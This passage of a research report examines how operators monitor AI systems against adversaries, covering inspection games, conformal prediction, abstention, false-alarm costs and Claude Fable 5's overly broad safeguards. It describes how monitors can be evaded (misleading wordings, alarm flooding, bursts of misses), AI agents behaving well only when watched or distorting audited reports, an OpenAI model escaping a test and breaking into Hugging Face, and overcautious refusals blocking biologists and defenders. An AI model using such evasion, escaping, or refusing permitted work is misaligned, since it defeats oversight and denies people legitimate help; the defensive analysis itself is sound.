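Singh tested this monitor on 48 series of 24 banking tasks. A language model again played the adversary, with access to the monitor's exact rule and running total. It caused an average of 12.00 violations per series without a monitor and 3.81 with one. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 series and raised no false alarms in 48 series without an attack. A monitor that made a single bet did somewhat worse, allowing an average of 4.71 violations.

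Stopping the system also stopped its useful work, and the average number of tasks completed or attempted fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so most of the fall in violations came from tasks that never ran. The rest came from the adversary attacking less often, on 68% of tasks compared with 99% when there was no monitor. Singh calculated that an ideal adversary could have averaged 5.62 violations against the same monitor, more than this one did.

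A monitor of this kind needs time to gather evidence. When Singh replayed the four-task banking runs through it, it would have prevented only 0.44 of the 2.00 violations per run. It doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible, such as sending money that nobody can recover. In those cases, operators need a control that acts before the action goes through, such as requiring human approval for large transfers.

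### Inspecting at random

Checking every task may cost too much, especially if people have to do it. An operator can check a random share instead, and game theorists have studied how large that share needs to be. The first serious work on these "inspection games" dates from the early 1960s and concerned arms control, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

Suppose an opponent gains g by cheating unnoticed, loses F if caught, and neither gains nor loses by behaving honestly. If the operator inspects a random share q of cases, and an inspection always exposes cheating, then the opponent gains (1 − q)g − qF on average by cheating. The opponent has no incentive to cheat if this is zero or less, which requires q to be at least g/(g + F). With g = 1 and F = 9, inspecting 10% of cases is enough. At exactly 10%, the opponent does equally well by cheating or behaving honestly,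 so a careful operator would inspect slightly more.

The result depends on the opponent's overall chance of being caught. If inspections expose only half of all cheating, the operator has to inspect 20% of cases, and if they expose less than 10%, even inspecting every case won't deter cheating. Avenhaus shows that false alarms also weaken deterrence, because they penalize honesty. If half of all inspections of honest cases led to the same loss of 9, the operator would have to inspect about 18% of cases.

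### Keeping inspections unpredictable

Avenhaus applied the inspection game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger tempted to travel without a ticket compares the fare with the chance of a fine, so the share of passengers checked should be at least the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly matched this. In theory, the fines should then have paid for the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets. The people the checks were meant to deter were therefore less likely to be checked than the average passenger.

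A fixed quota of inspections can also let the opponent learn when cheating is safe. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, while the opponent sees each one. Suppose there is one inspection for ten days, and the opponent loses nine times as much if caught as it gains by cheating undetected. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should give each of the first nine days a 1 in 19 chance of inspection and the last day a 10 in 19 chance. If the inspector commits to this plan, the opponent behaves until the inspection has happened and cheats afterwards. It can cheat safely if the inspection falls in the first nine days, and the chance of that is 9 in 19, or 47%.

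The inspector could instead decide at random each day, with a 10% chance of inspecting. This also averages one inspection every ten days, but the opponent never knows that a day is safe, so the 10% chance deters cheating throughout. A certificate that ends all inspection has the same flaw as the quota, because the opponent knows when the last check is over.

Random checks still have to be frequent enough to catch a brief attack. Singh gives a formula for attacks that last a fixed time and don't depend on when the checks fall. If an attack lasts one day in a 30-day month and the operator makes ten checks at random moments, there is a 71% chance that all ten miss it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 89 checks.

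Many operators choose what to inspect by how suspicious it looks, which makes sense for accidental faults, but an adversary can influence what looks suspicious. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar problem with five language models that had to report causal factors. The models distorted their reports more, and more often gave a real factor a score of zero, when auditing increased with what they reported than when it didn't depend on the report. The paper treats this as evidence only of the effect's direction. In its simulation of a perfectly rational agent, a minimum level of auditing independent of the report was enough to restore honest reporting.

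*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered when a monitoring threshold is crossed, so that AI agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### What deterrence assumes

Raising the penalty F from 9 to 99 lowers the share that must be inspected from 10% to 1%, but it doesn't reduce cheating if inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a cheater raises it by 20. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 1 in 20 opponents cheat, so in equilibrium 5% of them do, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only leads inspectors to check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks it.

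This paradox depends on perfectly rational players. When Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations whose members copied more successful peers, high penalties suppressed cheating. An operator can also avoid the paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a suitable plan can get the inspected party to act legally. Automation makes this commitment easier, because software can keep sampling at the same rate even when it finds nothing, as long as nobody lowers the rate to save money.

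The 10% figure also assumes an opponent who weighs gains against losses, knows roughly how often inspections happen, and wants to avoid the penalty. Avenhaus deliberately leaves moral motives out of the ticket example. People who would behave honestly anyway need less inspection, but opponents who have much less to lose than to gain need far more. If a banned user can open a new account in a minute, the penalty F might be only a tenth of the gain g, and the operator would have to inspect 91% of cases. If one success is worth 1,000 to an attacker who would lose only 9 if caught, the operator would have to inspect over 99%.

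If the opponent is an AI system, the penalty might be retraining or shutdown. These measures would deter the system only if they interfered with its goals and it considered the chance of inspection. Penalties don't deter accidental failures, so inspecting 10% of cases would only catch about 10% of those failures.

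## Can one monitor give both guarantees?

Operators often can't tell whether failures arise by chance or an opponent is choosing them, and the answer may change from week to week. They would benefit from a single monitor that does as well as possible on random data and keeps a worst-case guarantee if an opponent chooses the cases. Theorists call this combination the "best of both worlds". Whether it is possible depends on what the operator wants guaranteed. Some of the clearest answers come from conformal prediction, a way of putting error limits on any model's predictions.

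### Prediction sets from past scores

Suppose a monitor sorts requests into ten topics, several of them dangerous. For each request, it returns a prediction set, which lists every topic it can't rule out. If the set contains only harmless topics, the request goes through. Otherwise a person checks it. A miss is a set that leaves out the right topic, and coverage is the chance that the set includes it. The operator chooses a target miss rate α, say 10%.

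*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the standard method, split conformal prediction. The operator takes, say, 999 past requests whose right topics are known and scores how badly the right topic fits each one, for example as one minus the probability that the model gave that topic. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new request, the set includes every topic that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every topic the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

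If the requests are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 old ones. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and in that case the set includes the right topic. The argument works for any model, but a bad model produces large sets, so more requests go to people.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from one sample may be slightly off. The error shrinks if the monitor keeps adding new requests to its calibration data. A bound quoted in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) implies that after 10,000 i.i.d. requests, coverage is on average within about half a percentage point of the target.

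An opponent can defeat this method by finding a wording that makes the right topic look unlikely. The score then exceeds the threshold, and repeating the request causes a miss every time until the calibration data reflect these requests. No method can promise 90% coverage on every case against such an opponent and still be informative. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) points out that such a method's sets would have to include at least 90% of all possible answers on average. A method can still guarantee the average miss rate over a long run.

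### Correcting the threshold after each case

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method with such a guarantee, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). In the version that later papers analyze, the monitor adjusts its threshold q after every case:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

Here e(t) is 1 if the set at time t missed and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045, which makes later sets larger, and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level on average only if the monitor misses 10% of cases.

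The guarantee needs no assumption about where the cases come from. Scores lie between 0 and 1. If the threshold rises above 1, every topic qualifies, so the set can't miss and the threshold must fall. If it drops below 0, no topic qualifies, so the set must miss and the threshold must rise. The threshold therefore never ends up more than 1.05 from where it started. Its net change is 0.05 times the difference between the number of misses and 10% of cases, so that difference is never more than 21. Over 10,000 requests, there will be between 979 and 1,021 misses, even if an adaptive adversary chose every request.

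That range is narrower than chance alone would produce. With a perfect threshold and i.i.d. data, the number of misses in 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000), or 30. To stay within 21, ACI has to respond to chance misses. It raises the threshold after a miss even if nothing is wrong and lowers it after every hit, so the threshold keeps moving even when the data don't drift.

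Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that when ACI runs with a constant step on i.i.d. data, coverage for the next case returns to 0% infinitely often and to 100% infinitely often. An operator can't tell from this how long either would take, and with small steps the extremes could be very rare.

Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time, slightly faster than 1/√t. The threshold then settles on i.i.d. data, and the long-run miss rate still approaches the target on every sequence. But the monitor reacts slowly to a late change. With a step size of η = t^(−0.6), the step after a million cases is about 0.00025, and raising the threshold by 0.2 takes nearly 900 misses in a row. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest returning to a larger step if the data seem to have shifted, which a betting test could detect. The long-run guarantee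 still holds if such resets are rare enough.

### How much protection is free

Gui and colleagues asked how strict the long-run guarantee can be before it hurts performance on i.i.d. data. They require the miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of the target α on every sequence, after any number of cases T. The constant κ sets the overall tolerance, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the tolerance shrinks as T grows. Equivalently, the number of misses can differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β).

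Over 10,000 cases with a 10% target, the monitor should miss about 1,000, and chance alone moves that count by about 30. The count can be off by 100κ when β = 1/2, which is usually more than enough to allow for chance, but only by κ when β = 1, however long the monitor runs.

Gui and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the monitor with an oracle, an ideal predictor that knows the source of the data and has exactly 90% coverage on every case. They count the cases where only one of the two misses. Some disagreement, of order √T (about 100 here), is unavoidable because the monitor has to learn about the source from past cases. They prove that the guarantee doesn't raise this order for β up to 1/2. For larger β, the disagreement is of order T^β even for the best possible method.

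A rough calculation shows where T^β comes from. Even the oracle's count of misses drifts away from the target like a random walk. Suppose the guarantee lets the count be off by w. A random walk takes on the order of w² steps to drift that far, and in each stretch of w² cases the monitor has to depart from the oracle about w times to keep the count within w of the target. Over T cases, that makes about T/w departures, which is about T^β because w is about T^(1−β). With w = 10 and 10,000 cases, there are about 100 stretches with ten departures each, or 1,000 in total.

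The table gives orders of magnitude for 10,000 cases, leaving out constants.

| β | Allowed distance from 1,000 misses | Disagreement with the oracle, best method | Disagreement with the oracle, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 | 320 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the best method, the monitor runs split conformal prediction and counts its misses. If one more miss would break the upper limit, it returns the full set. If one more hit would break the lower limit, it returns an empty set, which always misses. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas ACI changes its threshold after every case. In simulations with 250,000 i.i.d. cases, these interventions barely reduced performance at β = 0.3, while at β = 0.7 the loss in performance grew roughly as predicted.

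Missing on purpose makes little sense for a safety monitor. But the result also covers guarantees with different limits above and below the target, and the looser limit determines the order of the penalty. An operator who only worries about too many misses can hold the excess to a constant and keep the penalty to order √T, as long as the count can fall below the target by a multiple of √T. The unused misses offset bad luck.

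*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies the strictest version, in which misses may never exceed 10% of the cases so far. The first nine sets have to be full, since even one miss would break the limit. Liu measures the extra set size, which is closer to the time an operator spends reviewing. Even with perfect knowledge of an i.i.d. source, the total extra size over T cases is at least of order log T if the operator adds it up only at an end date known in advance, when no reserve is needed. If the expected total has to stay low at every point, the order rises to T^(1/3). For 10,000 cases, these are about 9 and 22 before constants.

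All these drawbacks are for calm data. Under attack, the guarantee still holds, but the monitor may stop being useful. If an opponent can make every ordinary set miss, the monitor can keep its miss rate near 10% only by returning the full set in the other 90% of cases, and all of those requests would then go to a person. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) points out that returning the full set every time satisfies any coverage target. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the data drift.

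### An opponent who injects cases

Most traffic on a real service probably comes from ordinary users, with some attacks mixed in, so an operator may not need protection against an opponent who controls every case. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. Clean cases arrive at random from one source, and an opponent can inject any number of other cases among them. The monitor calls each case harmful or harmless, or it abstains, usually passing the case to a slower or safer process. Wrong answers always count against the monitor, but abstentions count only on clean cases, because the operator accepts caution on injected ones. The monitor is never told which cases the opponent injected.

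The difficulty depends on how flexibly the possible rules can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose each rule calls a request harmful if its risk score is above some cutoff. A single request can get either answer, depending on the cutoff. But if two requests have different scores, no cutoff makes the lower-scoring one harmful and the higher-scoring one harmless, so d is 1. If each rule instead compares a weighted sum of nine features with a cutoff, d is 10.

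A finite d is enough for learning from random cases, but not against an opponent who picks every case. With the cutoff rules, the opponent can keep sending a request whose score is halfway between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. Each request halves the gap between those scores but never closes it, and either answer could be right, so the monitor can be wrong every time.

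The monitor makes no mistakes if it abstains whenever a score falls in the gap. It is not penalized for abstaining on injected cases, and those cases narrow the gap once it learns the right answers. A clean case falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cutoff than all earlier clean cases on the same side. At most two of the first i clean cases are the closest on their side, so the chance that the latest one is among them is at most 2/i. Over a million clean cases, this adds up to at most about 29 needless abstentions on average.

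More flexible rules don't have such a simple gap. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that works for any set of rules with a finite d, if the monitor knows the distribution of clean cases. The monitor tracks a number that measures how much the remaining rules can still disagree on clean cases. For each new case, it works out what this number would become if either answer were correct. If both answers would leave more than three quarters of it, the monitor abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more, so a mistake always removes at least a quarter.

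The number starts no higher than (1 + b)^d, where the operator chooses b, and it can't fall below 1. The monitor can therefore make at most d ln(1 + b)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues prove that in T rounds it also makes at most 2T/b needless abstentions on average. With d = 10, a million rounds and b set to a million, the limits are about 480 mistakes and 2 needless abstentions. Setting b to 1,000 halves the limit on mistakes to about 240 but raises the limit on needless abstentions to 2,000. The limit on mistakes holds against an adaptive adversary, however many cases it injects.

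The guarantees are much weaker if the monitor doesn't know the clean source, because it must learn from a history that the opponent can distort, for example by repeating one case many times. Against an oblivious adversary, the best achievable order is √(dT), which, ignoring constants, is about 3,200 mistakes and 3,200 needless abstentions in the same example. The proven upper bound on mistakes at this setting is about 21,500, while the proven lower bound on mistakes and needless abstentions together is only about 3. These bounds therefore show how errors grow with d and T, but they are too loose to predict how many a particular monitor would make.

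An operator can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more, but many of the extra abstentions will be needless. In this example, reducing mistakes to the order of 100 means accepting on the order of 100,000 needless abstentions, as much as a tenth of all traffic.

Less is known about adaptive adversaries when the clean source is unknown. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, asked whether every set of rules with a finite d can have good guarantees. Blanchard and colleagues prove such guarantees only for rules with more structure, such as weighted sums. For nine features and a million rounds, their bound is far larger than a million, so it guarantees nothing.

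The model also leaves out the work of checking injected cases. If the monitor sends them all to human reviewers, an opponent could inject more than they can check, which would delay clean cases too.

### Where no method is best in both worlds

In some problems, a single method does nearly as well as possible on both random data and data chosen by an adversary. The best-known examples are bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. Performance is usually measured by regret, the shortfall compared with always picking the best single option. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) describes a general way to turn many worst-case methods into ones that also do well on random data. Over T rounds, regret is of order log T on random data if one option is clearly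 best, and of order √T against an adversary. For a million rounds, that is about 14 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. If an adversary corrupts only some of the results, regret rises gradually with the amount of corruption.

An operator could use such a method to choose among several filters. But this kind of regret doesn't account for how attackers would have responded to a different choice, the problem that Arora and colleagues identified.

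The answer changes if the learner has to name the best option at the end. Suppose an operator has 200 candidate monitors and a fixed number of trials. On random data, the operator does better by dropping weak candidates early and using the remaining trials on the close contenders. An adversary can exploit this by making the early results misleading. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) shows that picking candidates uniformly at random throughout is close to optimal against a worst-case adversary.

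Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also prove that no method can be optimal in both random and rigged worlds. For example, candidate A might be the best from start to finish in a random world, but do badly at first in a rigged world and then just as well as in the random one. In the rigged world, A's poor start leaves candidate B with the better total. A method that tried A only a few times early on has too little data to distinguish the two worlds, so if it is almost certain to pick A in the random world, it will often pick A in the rigged one too. They show that a method whose errors on random data are rare enough must be wrong at least 1 time in 16 on some rigged set of results.

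How many extra trials robustness requires depends on how the candidates' quality is spread. The two guarantees don't conflict if, for example, all the weaker candidates are equally far behind. In the worst case the paper identifies, robustness multiplies the number of trials needed by about √(K/2) for K candidates, or about 10 for 200 candidates. The paper's compromise is to try the candidate currently ranked r-th with a probability proportional to 1/r. With 200 candidates, the current favorite gets 17% of the trials, and the lowest-ranked one still gets about a sixth of an equal share. Apart from logarithmic factors, this method does as well on random data as any robust method can.

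Srinivas found a similar conflict for prediction sets when their width matters. The task is to predict a number between 0 and 1 with an interval, and the benchmark is the narrowest fixed interval that would have met the coverage target in hindsight. A method can match that width with few extra misses on exchangeable data, but not on arbitrary sequences.

Suppose the target is to cover half of 10,000 outcomes, and the first 5,000 all lie between 0 and 0.01. If the rest spread out between 0 and 1, the monitor can keep its intervals narrow by covering the early outcomes. If the rest shrink to between 0 and 0.0001, it should skip the early outcomes and cover the later ones with an interval a hundredth as wide. But it has to decide whether to cover the early outcomes before the later ones arrive.

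In general, a monitor that keeps its intervals within a factor μ of the best width on every sequence must exceed its target miss rate by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ, where w is the narrowest width that matters. For w of one in a million and μ = 10, that factor is about 6 before constants. Srinivas proves that any method with such a width guarantee also misses too often on some sequence even when the data are i.i.d. With the same w and μ, the excess is a factor of about 2 for a 10% target and about 6 for a 0.1% target, again before constants.

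This is consistent with the finding that protection can come without a tradeoff up to β = 1/2, because Gui and colleagues count misses and disagreements with the oracle, while Srinivas also requires narrow intervals. An operator with plenty of reviewers may care mostly about misses, but Srinivas's result is more relevant when reviewing time is scarce.

### What an average leaves out

A limit on the average miss rate can permit a long burst of misses because, as Liu notes, a cap on total misses doesn't control the rate over a recent window. If a monitor with a 10% cap missed only 5% of its first 100,000 cases, it has 5,000 unused misses, and an opponent could use them all in a row. ACI with a constant step limits such bursts because its threshold can move only within a limited range. In the earlier example, the excess is at most 21 misses in any stretch of cases, however quiet the period before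 it. This is a reason to accept some wobble if attacks are likely to come in bursts.

Averages can also hide rare cases. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a monitor that labels every request harmless is right 99.99% of the time but misses every harmful one. An operator can calibrate the monitor separately on harmful cases so that the target applies to them, but this requires enough known examples of harm.

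Most of these methods also assume that the monitor learns the right answer after every case, which is often unrealistic in oversight, but researchers have begun to relax this assumption. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) gives a long-run guarantee against an adaptive adversary when the monitor learns the answer only if its prediction set contained that answer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* lets the monitor see the answer only when it declines to predict and asks for it, but assumes an oblivious adversary. Blanchard and colleagues also cover monitors that never learn the answer after abstaining, and their guarantee is about as good as before against an oblivious adversary.

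The most serious omission is the possibility that a single miss is catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of low average regret assumes every mistake can be repaired. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. If that chance is always 99.9%, the average risk per round is only 0.1%, but the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

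Plaut and colleagues model an AI agent that can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. They assume throughout that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Even then, they show that in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor could always avoid one. But if the agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, it can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor. The set is simple enough if its VC dimension, a measure of complexity, is finite and the inputs are sufficiently random, but the proof needs a stricter condition if an opponent can pick each input exactly. The assumption about similar inputs may be reasonable for ordinary variation, but an attacker will look for inputs where it fails.

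## What does protection against the worst case cost?

A monitor is harder to defeat if it flags borderline cases as well as clearly harmful ones, because an opponent then has to disguise a request more thoroughly. But most borderline cases come from people who mean no harm. Harm is also so rare on most services that even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

### When almost every alarm is false

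Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95 of those. The table shows what happens at three false positive rates if a person spends three minutes on each alarm. Anthropic reported the two higher rates for successive versions of its jailbreak filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewing time per real case |
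|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | About 38,000 | 0.25% | 20 hours |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 1.9% | 2.7 hours |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 49% | 6 minutes |

At the highest rate, 0.38%, reviewing every alarm would take about 240 people working eight-hour days, compared with about 32 at 0.05%. Catching the other five harmful exchanges at the 0.38% rate would only raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.25% to 0.26%.

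*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small office network logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For most alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be around 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

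One person could probably check 100 alarms in a day, but Axelsson worried that this person would soon stop taking them seriously. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. By that standard, reviewers would ignore a monitor with either of Anthropic's rates if every alarm went to them.

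An opponent can exploit tired reviewers. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle a building's alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. On an AI service, an attacker could send thousands of harmless requests that look suspicious and hide a harmful one among them.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model re-examines the alarms raised at the 0.38% rate and confirms 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 470 alarms remain, of which 19% are real, and three people could review them all. But this assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, and they will often wrongly flag the same exchanges. The second check also makes evasion easier for an opponent, because a harmful request now escapes if either model misses it. Even with no opponent, the number of harmful requests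 caught falls from 95 to 90.

Operators can also delay their response to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense if an intruder will leave more traces, but it's little use when a single answer from the AI does the damage.

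### Guarding against some failures but not all

Protection is cheaper if failures are independent, because they then rarely all happen at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim worked out how much protection is enough in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper about making plans when some of the numbers are uncertain. The planner chooses a number Γ and makes sure that the plan works even if any Γ of the uncertain quantities take their worst values together. If all n quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance that the plan fails is at most

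exp(−Γ²/(2n))

Suppose a company reviews alarms from 200 customers. Each usually produces 100 alarms a day but may produce from 50 to 150. To be ready for all 200 reaching their maximum on the same day, the company needs enough reviewers for 30,000 alarms. With Γ = 43, it plans for 43 customers reaching their maximum while the rest stay at 100, so it needs enough reviewers for 20,000 + 43 × 50 = 22,150 alarms. By the bound, the chance of exceeding that number is below 1%. The company pays for spare capacity to review 2,150 alarms instead of 10,000.

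This works because independent deviations mostly cancel out. Even if each of the 200 customers were always at one extreme or the other, a typical day's total would be off by only about as much as 14 customers (the square root of 200) at their maximum. Guarding against 43 allows for about three times that.

An opponent can make the deviations happen at the same time. If someone plants text on a popular website that sets off the filter whenever a customer's AI agent reads it, all 200 customers might reach their maximum on the same day. The company would then have 7,850 alarms that nobody could review, and the real attack might be among them. Even if only 44 customers reached their maximum and the rest stayed at their usual level, the alarms would exceed the company's capacity.

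The plan still works if no more than 43 customers deviate, whatever the cause. But to protect against an opponent, the company has to base Γ on how many customers one attack could reach. The gap between that number and the Γ needed for independent deviations grows with the number of customers. With 20,000 customers, independent deviations require a Γ of about 430, or 2% of them, while a weakness they all share still exposes all 20,000. An accident such as a faulty software update can also affect everyone at once, so it isn't safe to assume independence just because nobody is attacking.

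### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards it knew were too broad, because this let it release the model sooner. Safety classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. Those requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of the requests would be harmless.

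Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary between blocked and allowed requests only a little, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may get answers to requests in the margin but not to dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

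The margin affected some users far more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Biologists could hardly use the model for work, though users such as novelists might not have noticed the block. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Biologists could still use the weaker model in the meantime.

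An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, while the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. This suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks came from a crude classifier and weren't necessary for protection. The remaining fallbacks may be harder to remove. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the update, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. In these fields, the same request can come from a researcher or an attacker. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

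For programmers, though, the safeguards became stricter after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

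Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* reports that for people programming in C, C++ and Rust, words such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe" (an ordinary keyword in Rust) could trigger the filter. In some cases, Fable 5 handed even a search for unused lines of code to the weaker model.

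Test scores give a rough idea of how much ability users lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. That is an extreme case, since the classifiers watched for science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty.

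Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models, and at first hid the restriction from users. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a restriction helps against an adaptive adversary, who learns less from each attempt. But legitimate users then can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so they don't know to check the work or use another model.

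### Refusals without a filter

A model's own training can also make it refuse too much. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which models received requests to get around rules. Some rules had a defect that made it reasonable to break them, such as coming from an illegitimate authority or not allowing for a justified exception. Others deserved to be enforced and served as controls.

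Models usually refused to help even when the rule was defective. They helped in 32.9% of cases where the authority was illegitimate and 22.7% of those where an exception was justified. They often identified the defect, since 56.5% of their refusals on defective rules discussed it. GPT-5.4 helped in just under 10% of cases with defective rules, with or without extra reasoning.

The differences between models suggest a tradeoff. GPT-5.4-mini helped with 7.7% of the requests about defective rules and Grok-4 with 58.0%, but Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the control cases. An operator can't use these figures to estimate how often a chatbot will turn away a chemistry student, because breaking a bad rule is different from asking for dangerous knowledge. But the figures show that measuring only one kind of error can make a model look better than it is.

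### Defenders blocked during an attack

A false positive does more harm when it blocks someone who is trying to stop an attack. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) describes an incident from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused a forensic request during the investigation, and switching to GLM-5.2, a model the company could run itself, delayed its response.

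Bianco calls this loss the "safety penalty" and argues that it doesn't affect attackers, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. People analyzing an attack often need to ask what a piece of malicious code does or how an exploit works. Attackers ask the same questions, so a filter that checks only the text will have difficulty telling the two groups apart.

The case doesn't show how common such refusals are, and Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because hosting models is its business. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. Another remedy is to give verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. But this helps only defenders who got approval before the emergency.

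### Scoring security and usefulness together

Operators need a way to compare a strict filter with a looser one. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threat model called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model) that scores attackers and ordinary users separately. Its basic unit is a session, a series of messages in which the sender can react to each response. An attacker's session fails if the defense blocks every attempt, and a user's session succeeds if it blocks nothing.

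The attacker failure rate, Q, is the share of attackers who never get through. The session completion rate, R, is the share of users who are never blocked. The score for a defense is

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the developer gives to usefulness. Blocking everything gives a perfect Q but an R of zero.

A filter's error rates are much higher per session than per message. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, and that its errors are independent from one message to the next. Over 20 messages, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, and a harmless user has about a 10% chance of being blocked at least once. Q is therefore 36% and R is about 90%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often than this.

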